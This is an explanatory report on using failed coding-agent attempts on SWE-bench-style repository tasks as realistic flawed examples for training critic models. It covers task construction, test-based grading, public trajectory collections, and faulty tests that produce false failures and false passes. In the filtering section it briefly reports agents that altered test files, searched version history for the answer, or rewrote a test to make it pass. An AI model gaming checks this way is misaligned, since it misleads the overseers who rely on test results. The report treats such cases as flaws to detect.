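# Failed coding-agent attempts on repository tasks as a source of realistic flaws for training critics

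## What is a failed coding-agent attempt, and why would a critic learn from it?

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands in a software project. When it stops, it submits a set of code changes. Researchers measure such agents mostly on repository tasks, which require fixing a real bug or adding a real feature in an existing project, and automated tests decide whether the change works. Many attempts fail, leaving flawed code that a model wrote while trying to do the task properly. These failures interest people who build critics, which are models that judge the work of other models. A critic needs examples of flawed work to learn to recognise it, and realistic flaws with reliable labels are hard to find.

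### One task, from issue to verdict

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned the history of 12 popular Python projects into 2,294 tasks, and most later work follows their format. They started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's developers either merge or reject. They kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing. They also dropped tasks whose tests call functions introduced by the developers' solution, since nobody could guess the names.

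SWE-bench reduces each pull request to a short record. Six of the fields listed in its documentation matter here: the problem statement (the text of the issue), the base commit (an identifier for the exact version of the code before the repair), the reference patch (the developers' change that resolved the issue), the test patch (their changes to the tests), and two lists of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the repair and should pass after it, while pass-to-pass tests already pass and must keep passing.

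One example of a repository task is astropy-14365, which comes from Astropy, a library for astronomers. One of the library's modules reads tables in a plain-text format called QDP. A user reported that Astropy stops with an error on a file beginning with "read serr 1 2" because the module requires commands in capitals, although the QDP program itself ignores case. The developers' fix changed two lines. One change made the pattern that classifies each line ignore case, and the other made the code accept "no", the format's mark for a missing value, in lowercase too. An agent that attempts the task receives the issue and the code at the base commit, but not the reference patch or the test patch.

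The agent works through a scaffold, the software around the model that lets it read files, edit code and run commands. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the first scaffolds built for this purpose. At each step the model writes a short thought and one command, and the scaffold runs the command and returns the output to the model. SWE-agent's search tool returns at most 50 hits, its file viewer shows 100 lines at a time, and its editor discards any edit that introduces a serious syntax error. Runs usually begin with a script that reproduces the bug or a search for the responsible lines, then alternate between editing and running code. At the end the agent submits a patch, the set of code changes that counts as its answer. A trajectory is the full record of the attempt, including the task, messages, actions, tool outputs and final patch.

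Scaffolds differ in how much they do for the model, and these differences affect how attempts fail. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes OpenHands as an extensible platform with many tools, mini-SWE-agent as a bare command line, and Agentless as a fixed sequence of locating, repairing and validating instead of an open loop. When Yang and colleagues removed the syntax check from the editor, the share of tasks that GPT-4 Turbo resolved on a 300-task subset fell from 18.0 to 15.0 percent; a common way to fail was to introduce a syntax error and then edit the same snippet repeatedly. They also capped spending at $4 per task, and when a run hit the cap, the scaffold submitted whatever edits existed. Only 69 percent of runs on the full benchmark finished within the budget. Some failed patches are therefore unfinished work, and a critic trained on them without that information may learn to detect interrupted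 runs instead of errors.

Nobody reads the patch before the verdict. A script restores the base commit, installs the project, applies the test patch and then the agent's patch, and runs the tests. Write F for the set of fail-to-pass tests and P for the set of pass-to-pass tests. For a patch x, the rule is:

resolved(x) = 1 if every test t in F ∪ P passes on the code with x in place, and 0 otherwise.

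A test missing from the output counts as failed, and a patch that cannot be applied to the code scores 0. The label "resolved" or "unresolved" is the test result. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so most tests check that existing behaviour still works.

Jimenez and colleagues print an attempt on the Astropy task that is simpler than an agent run. They gave Claude 2, a 2023 model, the file that needed changing and asked for a patch in a single reply, with no scaffold. Claude 2 changed the pattern for commands from uppercase to lowercase. The new pattern matches the reporter's example but no longer matches uppercase commands, so files that Astropy used to read now break. The patch failed the task's one fail-to-pass test and some of its eight pass-to-pass tests, and the attempt therefore counts as unresolved. A script that only replayed the example from the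 issue might well have missed the fault, so an agent that reports reproducing and fixing a bug may still have broken something else.

The verdict is a single bit, but the test results beneath it hold a little more. Jimenez and colleagues sort patches that apply to the code into six outcomes:

| | All fail-to-pass tests pass | Some pass | None pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All pass-to-pass tests pass** | Resolved | Partially resolved | No-op |
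| **At least one pass-to-pass test fails** | Breaking resolved | Work in progress | Regression |

The Astropy patch is a regression, and failures like it were common. Given the right files, Claude 2 produced 968 patches that applied but did not resolve their task, and 907 of them passed none of the fail-to-pass tests. Near misses were rare at that stage, but Claude 2 wrote each patch in a single reply and could not run its own code, so these proportions are weak evidence about agents that can.

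Later benchmarks have kept the rule and made the tasks harder. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, some of which contain private code from startups. Its reference patches average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, compared with 32.8 lines and 1.7 files in SWE-bench. *FC-SWE* (2026), a method for training agents to recover from failed attempts, uses the original procedure in both training and evaluation, and passes the diagnostic output of one failed attempt to the next attempt.

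### What a critic does with a failure

Some critics return only a score. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes how the AgentScope system gives a fine-tuned model each candidate patch with a summary of its trajectory, then submits the patch that scores highest. The OpenHands developers trained a critic on agent trajectories for the same purpose. Other critics describe what is wrong. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) presents a critic trained at OpenAI that quotes a passage of code and comments on the fault in it. A score is enough to choose between patches or to reward a model during training. A developer repairing the code needs to know what the fault is, and so does anyone checking whether the critic is right, because a score alone doesn't identify a problem they can look for in the code.

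Scoring attempts and naming their flaws require different labels. A scoring critic can be trained on a large number of trajectories labeled with test verdicts. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains its critic, which it calls a verifier, this way, using equal numbers of passing and failing trajectories. A critic that names flaws has to learn where the error is and why it is an error, and a test verdict gives neither. For example, the failed Astropy test shows that a table did not load correctly, but someone reading the code has to connect that failure to a pattern about 200 lines away from the second line the developers changed. *SWE-Critix* leaves open whether its critic can help repair a failed trajectory by pointing out the errors in it, and whether its scores can replace test results when there are no tests. The second question matters a good deal in practice because users who ask an agent for a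 change have seldom written tests for it in advance.

A critic's training data must contain enough flaws. If nine in ten changes are sound, a critic that approves everything is right nine times in ten but never catches a flaw. Ordinary model output is a poor source of flaws on its own, because many answers contain no serious ones and human reviewers miss some of those that do occur.

### Planted bugs and natural flaws

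One solution is to use planted bugs, which are errors that a person, a program or a model instructed to do so puts into code on purpose. Whoever plants a bug knows where it is and what is wrong, so every example comes with its answer, and a written critique can be graded by checking whether it mentions the bug. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to plant bugs in code written by ChatGPT largely for this reason. Planting also lets the builder choose the number, type and subtlety of the bugs.

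A critic trained on planted bugs may learn to recognize the planter's habits, because training rewards it for using whatever separates flawed examples from sound ones. If the planter always changed one line of working code, such as by flipping a comparison or shifting an index by one, a critic could do well by looking for the line that doesn't fit its surroundings. It would then have little to go on with the Astropy patch, which is tidy and internally consistent but rests on an incomplete idea of how the rest of the file uses the pattern.

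Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) make a version of this objection in *BugPilot*, arguing that bugs made on purpose, for instance by small local changes to existing code, do not reflect how software development goes wrong. They instead had agents add a feature to a project and kept the cases where this accidentally broke existing tests. They judged the resulting bugs closer to the patterns in human edits. Because they aimed to train agents that repair code, their work supports the premise that planted bugs look different but does not show how the difference affects critics.

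An accidental error like this is a natural flaw, meaning one that a model makes while trying to do the task correctly. Failed repository attempts contain many such flaws. Claude 2, for example, broke the reading of capitals without being told to. The errors also arise in code of realistic size. SWE-bench projects average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, and a change in one place can break something far away. Once the tasks exist, labelling the attempts takes almost no human labour because the tests supply the labels. GPT-4 Turbo in SWE-agent resolved 286 of the 2,294 tasks, which left 2,008 failures from a single evaluation. Stronger models leave fewer failures, but they still produce many on harder tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 43.6 percent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, leaving more than 400 unresolved.

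A failed attempt comes with a weaker label than a planted bug, because the builder knows that a test failed but not, as with a planted bug, what is wrong with the code. Someone, or some model, has to work out the cause afterwards. Test results can also be misleading. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) found in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that some patches pass the tests but are still wrong.

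We can distinguish four causes of failure. An agent may change the wrong file, leaving the faulty code unchanged. It may fix the reported example but miss related cases, as an Astropy patch would if it made the line pattern ignore case but forgot the lower-case "no". It may break unrelated behaviour. In the SWE-bench study, a model asked to correct how the documentation tool Sphinx formats one section when a certain setting is on wrote code that acted as if the setting were on for everybody. Or the agent may misread the issue, as Claude 2 seems to have done when a user complained that the code checker Pylint gives a false warning about a common way of arranging imports. The patch rearranged Pylint's own imports in that way and left the warning in place.

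A critic that could find and explain errors like these would be useful, but benchmark tasks differ from the work that agents do for real users, so it is unclear how closely failed benchmark attempts resemble the flaws a critic must catch in deployed work. Deng and colleagues wrote detailed requirements for each of their tasks to remove ambiguity, and they acknowledge that real tasks can be under-specified. The flaws are also selected differently. Some test exposed every benchmark failure, whereas a change that reaches a critic in deployed work may already have passed all the project's tests, leaving only the flaws those tests miss.

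## How are failed attempts collected, and what do the public collections hold?

Most public collections of failed attempts are by-products of collecting successful ones. Teams that train coding agents need examples of an agent solving real tasks, so they run an existing agent on thousands of issues and look for patches that pass the tests. The same runs produce tens of thousands of failures. The teams choose what to record and discard to suit agent training, so anyone training a critic is limited to the data they kept.

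### Building tasks that can run

The first step is to turn issues into tasks whose tests run reliably. The cloud company Nebius describes its process in *Scaling data collection for training software engineering agents* (2024). It started with about 640,000 pull requests from some 38,000 Python projects and kept merged changes that resolved a single issue, included tests, and touched at most seven files and 300 lines. That left about 110,000. A script then installed each project under Python 3.8 and applied SWE-bench's check, which compares test results before and after the change. About 6 percent, or 6,411 tasks, passed.

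The surviving tasks come disproportionately from projects that are easy to install. Nebius acknowledges it may have missed projects that list their dependencies badly, need an older Python or combine server code with a web interface. The projects are also small, averaging about 72 non-test files, compared with roughly 3,000 in SWE-bench. An agent therefore has fewer chances to break something far from its edit.

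Nebius later built a larger multilingual set of tasks, which several language models filter and label (Badertdinov, *Meet SWE-rebench-V2*). The set has more than 32,000 tasks in 20 programming languages, according to *Open-SWE-Traces* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA project that draws on it.

*SWE-smith* creates tasks without relying on reported issues. It changes the code of a working Python project so that existing tests fail, and each task is to repair the planted bug. The method produced 50,000 tasks from only 128 repositories.

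An easy check at this stage is to run the reference patch, the developers' own fix, in the new environment. If it does not pass, a failed attempt there is not evidence that the agent made a mistake. Nebius' *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B* (2025) reports that the company had trouble applying the reference patches for 16 of 500 evaluation tasks and left those tasks out.

### Running the agent and storing the result

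The next step is to run an agent several times on each task. For *CoderForge-Preview* (2026), released by Together AI, another cloud company, the agent made four attempts at each SWE-smith task and eight at each task from two other sources, with at most 100 steps per attempt. The model chose its words with some randomness, so attempts at the same task could differ. Generating the whole collection cost about $130,000, or roughly 50 cents per attempt. *SWE-Master* (2026) uses 3 to 12 attempts per issue, partly to measure how hard each issue is.

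The script that applies and tests the patches can introduce errors. Nebius found that OpenHands patches need extra processing before they apply correctly, and that an evaluation script without this step can reject valid patches.

What the makers store afterwards determines how useful a failure is to somebody else. Nebius's 2024 release has an unusually complete record:

| Field | Content | Use for a critic |
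|---|---|---|
| `instance_id` | Identifier of the task | Finds the issue, the original code, the reference patch and the tests |
| `model_name` | Model that made the attempt | Shows whether a critic has seen only one model's mistakes |
| `trajectory` | Messages, actions and tool outputs | Shows how the error arose |
| `generated` | Final patch | Contains the flawed code |
| `exit_status` | How the run ended | Separates submitted work from interrupted work |
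| `target` | Resolved or not | Gives the overall label |
| `eval_logs` | Output of the tests | Shows which tests failed and with what message |

Descriptions of later releases tend not to mention test output. Nebius describes an exit status and a resolved label for its 2025 set, and Together AI describes a single reward for each trajectory. From these fields alone, someone training a critic cannot tell a patch that fixed nothing from one that fixed the issue but broke an unrelated feature. The tasks and tests are public, so this information can be recovered, but only by rebuilding the environments and rerunning every patch.

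### Removing failures that have nothing to do with the code

Some attempts fail because a container crashes or a server times out, and these can make up a large share of the raw runs. *Failure as a Process* (2026) studied agents on command-line tasks, which differ from repository issues but run on similar infrastructure. In that study, 1,197 of 5,040 planned runs ended abnormally or never finished. Nebius traced some of its problems to running many containers at once, which made their builds time out. It raised the time limits by a factor of 2 to 10 and still could not guarantee that every run would complete.

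Crashes of this kind should clearly be discarded, but an agent that runs out of steps or context (the amount of text the model can take in at once) is harder to classify. It may have used up its steps or context by repeating a useless command, which is a real mistake even if the patch is merely unfinished. Of the 66,647 unresolved attempts in Nebius's 2024 set, 30.4 percent ran out of context, and only 57.6 percent, or about 38,000, ended with the agent submitting a patch as finished. A critic that reads only patches should probably learn from those submitted patches alone, while one that reads whole trajectories could use the other attempts too, if it is told how each run ended.

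Projects differ in which attempts they discard. For its 2025 set, Nebius removed only patches that could not be applied to the code. *SWE-Critix*, which trains its critic on CoderForge-Preview, drops attempts that have no patch or are longer than 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), which removes 16 percent of the data.

Ahmad and colleagues filter much more strictly. They discard any run that reached the step limit, even if its patch resolved the issue. They also remove attempts that altered the test files, made malformed tool calls or searched the project's version history for the answer. These rules are sensible for training an agent, but they remove some of the most useful examples for training a critic, such as an agent rewriting a test to make it pass, which a reviewer would very much want to catch.

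### Why many releases contain only successes

In rejection sampling, developers generate several answers to each problem, check them and train a new model on those that pass. *Software Engineering LLMs* (2026) describes this as common practice in training coding models. The reason, according to Nebius, is that a model trained on unfiltered attempts copies their mistakes and adds some of its own, and the errors accumulate if that model generates the next round of data.

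Teams have no further use for the failures once training is finished, and some do not publish them. A comparison by Nebius lists two releases that contain only successes, one with 3,231 trajectories from the R2E-Gym project and one with 65,994 from a group called Kwai-Klear. Other releases also include failures, which make up about 28,000 of SWE-smith's 49,897 trajectories and 5,564 of the 6,055 in an early SWE-Gym collection.

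Agent developers may become less willing to discard failed attempts. Ahmad and colleagues trained one version of their agent only on resolved attempts and another on all attempts. The second resolved 57.1 percent of the tasks in a multilingual version of SWE-bench, compared with 49.6 percent for the first. However, the full set of attempts is about three times as large, so the gain may come simply from having more data.

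In its 2024 work, Nebius also used failed attempts, but it cut each one off after the last good step, such as opening the right file. This removed the later steps, which contain the flaws a critic needs to train on.

### The main collections

Five public sources hold most of the failures that a critic builder could use today.

| Collection | Attempts | Unresolved | Scaffold | Generating model | Languages |
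|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoderForge-Preview | 258,134 | 102,990 (40%) | OpenHands | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Python |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 207,489 | Between about 95,000 and 142,000 | OpenHands, SWE-agent | MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3.5-122B | Nine |
| Nebius, 2024 | 80,036 | 66,647 (83%) | SWE-agent | Mostly fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B | Python |
| Nebius, 2025 | 67,074 | 34,913 (52%) | OpenHands | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Python |
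| SWE-bench leaderboard | At least 64,380 | Varies by agent | More than 40 | Many | Python |

The published files are worth checking for failures, because announcements can be ambiguous. Together AI writes that it releases the full set of trajectories, but also that it filters its data to keep only passing ones. Four attempts at each of 37,221 SWE-smith tasks and eight at each of the other 13,980 tasks would give 260,724 attempts. The collection has 258,134, so it includes almost every run, failures among them. *SWE-Critix* also trained and tested on failures taken from it.

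Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-rebench* page, built from the published trajectories in Nebius's 2025 set, lists a success rate of 47.95 percent over 6,271 tasks. This exactly matches the rate calculated from Nebius's own totals, and because it is below 100 percent, the published set must include failed attempts.

Open-SWE-Traces is less clear about how many attempts failed. Ahmad and colleagues report 65,244 resolved attempts and a pass rate of about 40.6 percent, but 65,244 is only 31.4 percent of the set's 207,489 trajectories. A 40.6 percent rate would fit a total of about 160,700, perhaps because some attempts have no usable test result. Anyone using the set as a source of failures should therefore select attempts with an explicit negative verdict, rather than assume that every attempt not marked as resolved failed. The set's great advantage is its range of languages, as more than three quarters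 of the trajectories concern languages other than Python, most commonly Go, TypeScript and JavaScript.

Nebius's 2024 set has the highest share of failures, mainly because its models were weak by current standards. The agent opened at least one of the files that needed changing in only 40 percent of the failed attempts, compared with 83 percent of the successful ones. Many of these failures would be easy for a critic to spot and would teach it little about a capable agent's mistakes. Nebius named SWE-agent as the scaffold in the original announcement but called the scaffold closed-source in a later comparison, which suggests a modified version.

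The leaderboard submissions are the most varied source. Developers who enter an agent upload its trajectories, and most recent entries are for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 hand-checked Python tasks. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) gathered 64,380 trajectories from these submissions and from Docent, a site that hosts agent transcripts, covering 126 combinations of model and scaffold. The trajectories have no common format, so reading them required 45 separate programs.

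*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) used a smaller set of 9,374 trajectories, in which 19 agents attempted the same 500 tasks with only a few gaps. Researchers can therefore compare the mistakes different agents made on the same task. But developers use these tasks to measure progress, so a critic trained on them has already seen the test questions. Together AI and Nebius both excluded these tasks from their training data for that reason.

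### Tasks with both a failed and a passing attempt

The most valuable failures come from mixed-outcome tasks, on which some attempts pass and others fail. If most training examples from a difficult project are failures and most from an easy one are successes, a critic can score well by recognising the project, without reading the patch. When a failed and a passing patch address the same issue, the project, issue and tests are identical, so only the attempt can explain the different outcomes. Whoever labels the data can also compare the failed patch with the passing one. *SWE-Critix* uses pairs in this way, asking a stronger model to explain why one attempt succeeded and the other failed.

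Such tasks are scarcer than the overall pass rates suggest. If every attempt at a task passes independently with probability p, then n attempts give a mixed outcome with probability

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Whether an attempt in CoderForge-Preview passes depends mostly on the task. About 60 percent of attempts pass, so if all the tasks were equally hard, four attempts would give a mixed outcome on 84 percent of them, and eight attempts on 98 percent. *SWE-Critix* took one passing and one failed attempt from every mixed-outcome task in its training portion, which gave 10,390 trajectories from 5,195 tasks, or roughly one in eight of about 41,000. The true share is probably a little higher, since long attempts and those without a patch had already been removed, but still far below 84 percent.

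Most failures in CoderForge-Preview have no passing attempt at the same task. All four attempts failed on 35.1 percent of the SWE-smith tasks. All eight failed on 19.7 percent of the R2E-Gym tasks and 26.1 percent of the tasks from SWE-rebench, Nebius's collection of real issues. These rates imply that tasks the model never solved account for about three quarters of the failures in the collection. Some of these tasks may be too hard for the model, and others may have faulty tests.

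*SWE-Trail* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern on harder issues. The model GLM-5.1 made five attempts at each of 300 issues. All five attempts passed on 37 issues, all five failed on 212, and the results were mixed on the other 51. Calculating from the paper's averages gives about 1,208 failures in total, of which only 148, or 12 percent, came from the mixed issues.

Repeated failures on one task also tend to resemble each other. Li and colleagues compared the files changed by different failed attempts at the same unsolved issue, dividing the number of files that both attempts changed by the number that either changed. The average was 0.841, where 1 means the two attempts changed exactly the same files. Five failures on one issue may therefore contain far fewer than five different mistakes, so the size of a collection may overstate its variety. Overlapping files do not prove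 that the errors are the same, because two patches can contain different errors in the same file.

A matched pair shows that something in the attempt mattered, but it does not always show where the attempt went wrong. Li and colleagues asked two models to find the first point at which a failed and a successful attempt at the same issue made meaningfully different decisions from a similar position. They excluded eight of the 51 mixed issues because the failed attempt had ended in a timeout or an error in the collection software. Of the remaining 43, one model found a suitable point in 26 and the other in 31, but both found one in only 20. Including the six issues where neither found one, the models agreed 26 times on whether a suitable point existed. Two models answering at random with the same frequencies would agree about 23 times.

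### Failures from reinforcement learning

By far the largest supply of failed attempts probably never becomes public. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and training makes the behaviour that earned a reward more likely. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes training a fairly small model on 64 tasks per step with eight attempts at each, or 512 attempts per step. Over 200 steps, that run comes to about 102,000 attempts, including both failures and successes, which is close to the total in many published collections combined.

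These attempts come in groups of eight on the same task, so many groups should contain both successes and failures. The training method needs this mix because it compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other seven. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Together AI also tried training on SWE-smith tasks but made little progress, often because every attempt in a group failed.

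A failure label would not always mean that the code is wrong. An attempt at a DeepSWE training task gets a reward of 1 if it passes a selected sample of the tests within five minutes (the official SWE-bench evaluation allows 30), and 0 if it fails one or runs out of time. A correct patch in a project with slow tests could therefore get a 0. The training process ignores attempts that reach a limit on time, text or steps, but a stored reward of 0 would not by itself distinguish them from attempts with wrong code.

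Together AI released the tasks, the code and the logs from training and evaluation, which is more than most developers release. The logs still fall short of a labelled collection with a patch and test results for every attempt. Such collections are probably scarce because a training run uses each attempt only once, and preparing the records for release takes work that doesn't improve the model. Companies may also be reluctant to show competitors how their models behave during training. Nebius says that its research focuses mainly on reinforcement learning, yet it released its trajectories to support the simpler method of training on successes.

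### How narrow the collections are

The public collections hold a large number of failures, but many come from nearly the same source. CoderForge-Preview and Nebius's 2025 set both used Qwen3-Coder-480B in versions of OpenHands released close together, and they hold about 138,000 failures from this combination. Their tasks also overlap, because CoderForge-Preview took 9,764 of its tasks from SWE-rebench and Nebius's set took all of its tasks from there. If a critic trained on one collection does well on the other, that is very little evidence of how it would handle a different agent.

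Some evidence suggests that the scaffold alone strongly affects an agent's trajectory. When Ahmad and colleagues trained an agent on OpenHands trajectories, it resolved 43.4 percent of the multilingual tasks when run in OpenHands but only 38.8 percent in SWE-agent. They attribute the drop to habits specific to the training scaffold. A critic that reads trajectories could learn similar habits, though one that reads only the final patch should be less affected.

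SWE-smith tasks, which contain planted bugs, make up 73 percent of the tasks in CoderForge-Preview and 57 percent of the failures. The agent's own mistakes on these tasks are still natural flaws. But if the agent edits the wrong function and leaves the planted bug in place, the planted bug makes the test fail, and a critic trained to point at that fault learns to find planted bugs. Researchers could identify these cases by checking whether the planted bug is still in the code after the agent's patch, which would be worth doing before calling the whole collection natural.

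The instructions were also narrow. Every agent in CoderForge-Preview received the same prompt, which required minimal changes, no edits to the tests and eight phases of work, from reading the issue to a final review. Together AI notes that most of the tasks are bug fixes and that the agent receives no user messages after the first, whereas real users interrupt and correct the agent and change their minds.

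*AgentLogs* (2026) partly fills this gap with 635,886 sessions in which GitHub's cloud agents worked on 40,565 public repositories, included regardless of outcome. The collection has linked pull requests and the results of the projects' automated workflows, but no tests written to check each request. Anyone building a critic therefore has to infer the quality of the agent's work from the developers' reactions and the projects' own checks.

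## Does a failing test prove that the patch is wrong?

A failing test proves only that the patched code did not behave as the test requires. On most repository tasks, the tests come from the same pull request as the reference patch, and the developers wrote them to confirm that one repair. The usual check is that the tests fail before the developers' change and pass after it, which does not show whether other correct repairs would pass or wrong ones would fail. The tests can therefore fail a sound patch (a false failure) or pass a flawed one (a false pass). False failures put sound code among a critic's examples of flawed code, and false passes do the reverse.

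### Sound patches that fail

One Pylint issue is a request for its diagram tool to read type hints. The developers' solution added a function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails with an import error. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this as an example of a narrow test, which enforces details of the implementation. Wide tests check for things not requested in the issue. For example, a pull request in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, fixed three bugs in one function. The benchmark task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

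Such tests were common among the tasks that models fail. OpenAI selected 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks. The tests were narrow in 35.5 percent and wide in 18.8 percent, and the remaining 5.1 percent had other problems. All 500 tasks had passed a 2024 review meant to remove such faults.

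The 59.4 percent figure covers only 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If the other 362 had no faults, the rate across all 500 would be about 16 percent. But anyone who collects failed attempts selects tasks in much the same way OpenAI did, so the higher figure is more relevant to training a critic. It is a share of tasks, though, and agents also write plenty of wrong patches for tasks with narrow tests, so the share of failed patches that are actually correct should be lower.

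OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark). Human engineers found 249 broken (34.1 percent), and OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30 percent. "Broken" includes tasks whose tests are too weak, so not all of these tasks produce false failures. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1 percent. An independent audit described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* estimated that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks are unsolvable because of ambiguities or narrow tests.

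Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, measured how strongly failures cluster on such tasks. They asked two language models to read each task's description and tests and judge whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Both models flagged 23 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35 percent of public SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The 30 best public submissions to SWE-bench Verified resolved an average of 31 percent of the flagged tasks and 88 percent of the others. These averages imply that flagged tasks account for nearly two thirds of those submissions' failures. The models flagged 85 percent of the tasks that none of the 30 submissions resolved.

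Flagged tasks might be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu also had a language model loosen the disputed requirements in the tests. They then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only fail-to-pass tests, and 61 percent passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so as a control they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. In the control, 29 percent passed, most of them on five tasks. They read some of these patches and found that on four of the five tasks the patches had missed a related case, which is a real error.

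At most 61 percent of the regraded patches were therefore sound. That is still 1,331 patches, out of about 3,800 failures by these submissions on the whole benchmark, so up to 35 percent of the best agents' remaining failures may be false for this reason alone.

The problem also affects tasks made for training. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of Python tasks. When a language model suspected that a test was too strict, a coding agent wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the reference patch on the disputed point. The researchers counted a task as faulty only if its tests rejected that fix and the models still considered the fix reasonable. By this measure, 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55 percent) were faulty. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the disputed requirements without seeing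 the verdicts, and agreed that neither the issue nor the repository settled the point for 33 of them.

Faulty tests were again most common on tasks the agent never solved. In a sample of 512 SWE-Gym tasks, 74 percent of those that a small model never solved in eight attempts had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20 percent of those it sometimes solved. Most failures in CoderForge-Preview also come from never-solved tasks, but its rate of false failures may be lower because its tasks are mainly planted bugs from SWE-smith. These bugs break existing tests, which were not written to confirm one particular repair.

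Mixed-outcome tasks are safer but can still mislead a critic. One pandas task in SWE-Gym is to add a warning that a certain way of passing JSON data will be withdrawn. The issue doesn't specify the wording, but the hidden test requires the developers' exact sentence. In one group of eight attempts, every patch added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and passed, while four others failed only because of the wording. A critic trained to prefer the passing patches in this group would learn to prefer the developers' wording.

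Knowing which tests a patch failed can help determine whether it is wrong. On the tasks that both of Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged, 90 percent of the failing patches failed only fail-to-pass tests, compared with 51 percent on tasks that neither flagged. A patch that fails a pass-to-pass test has usually broken something that worked before, even if the issue description was incomplete, so these patches are probably the most reliable examples of flawed code.

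### Failures caused by the test harness

Sometimes the harness, the software that runs the tests, is at fault. A missing test counts as failed, so a crash before the tests start produces the same verdict as a patch that fails every test.

In *Beyond Final Code*, Chen, Ma and Jiang (2026) examined the test logs of eight agents on SWE-bench Verified. They read 56 unresolved cases in which their software had found no Python error message. In 34 of these, the tests never ran, either because the environment failed to start or because the program exited early. In another 10, every test passed but the harness still recorded a failure. On each of three Astropy tasks, all eight agents failed for the same reason. Every agent passed all the tests for astropy-7606 but was marked unresolved, while the tests for the other two tasks could not start properly. SWE-bench's maintainers confirmed all three bugs.

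These 44 cases are only 2.4 percent of the 1,832 unresolved attempts, and the patch may have caused some of the early exits. But Chen and colleagues read only logs without a recognised error message, so they may have missed other harness faults. Harness faults seem to be a smaller source of noise than narrow tests and are easier to find. If several unrelated agents fail a task with exactly the same output, the harness is worth checking before attributing the failures to their patches.

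### Flawed patches that pass

Tests check a limited number of cases, so a flawed patch can pass all of them. Finding such flaws by reading every passing patch closely would take a lot of work. Differential testing reduces that work by running two versions of the program, one with the agent's patch and one with the reference patch, on the same input and looking for differences in behaviour.

Wang and colleagues applied this method to 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. As a simpler first check, they ran all of the project's test files, because SWE-bench runs only the ones that the developers changed in the pull request. They found that 7.8 percent of the patches failed a test that the reference patch passed.

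Their tool, PatchDiff, then wrote new tests in four steps:

1. It runs the developers' tests and records which functions lead to the code that either patch changed, then selects up to ten functions close to the change.
2. For each function, it gives a language model both patches and the relevant code, and asks for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
3. If the tests don't separate the patches and some fail with both, the model gets two chances to repair them.
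4. It runs each promising test 20 times with each patch. A test survives only if it passes all 20 times with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

PatchDiff found that 29.6 percent of the passing patches behaved differently from the reference patch. A patch that differs can still be correct, because the issue may allow more than one solution. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches and judged 22 to be wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide on the other 51, mostly because the issue did not say how the code should behave in the disputed case. Counting only the certain errors, they estimated that 11 percent of all passing patches are wrong. The true figure could be much higher, depending on how many of the 51 are wrong.

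One of the 22 wrong patches was meant to fix a bug in SymPy, which rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates when automatic evaluation was off. The agent CodeStory made SymPy skip the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. The tests passed, but SymPy then also accepted points that really had them. PatchDiff exposed the error with a test that creates such a point. Half of the 22 patches, including this one, solved the reported problem but broke something else.

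*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) had earlier suggested a larger problem. Three researchers compared 251 passing patches by SWE-agent and GPT-4 with the reference patches. They judged 12.75 percent incorrect and 14.74 percent incomplete, and found that another 3.59 percent changed different files or functions. They attribute all of these, about 31 percent in total, to weak tests. However, they relied on reading the patches and did not write new tests to demonstrate each error, and a patch that changes different files or functions can still work. The 11 percent from Wang and colleagues is better supported, though it comes from stronger agents and a more carefully checked set of tasks.

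Zhang and colleagues found more false passes under a strict rule. They counted a passing patch as false only if two models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it changed behaviour which the reference patch left unchanged. Of 1,854 distinct passing patches by their small model, 26.1 percent met both conditions. Incomplete fixes did not count, so the full share of flawed patches is probably higher.

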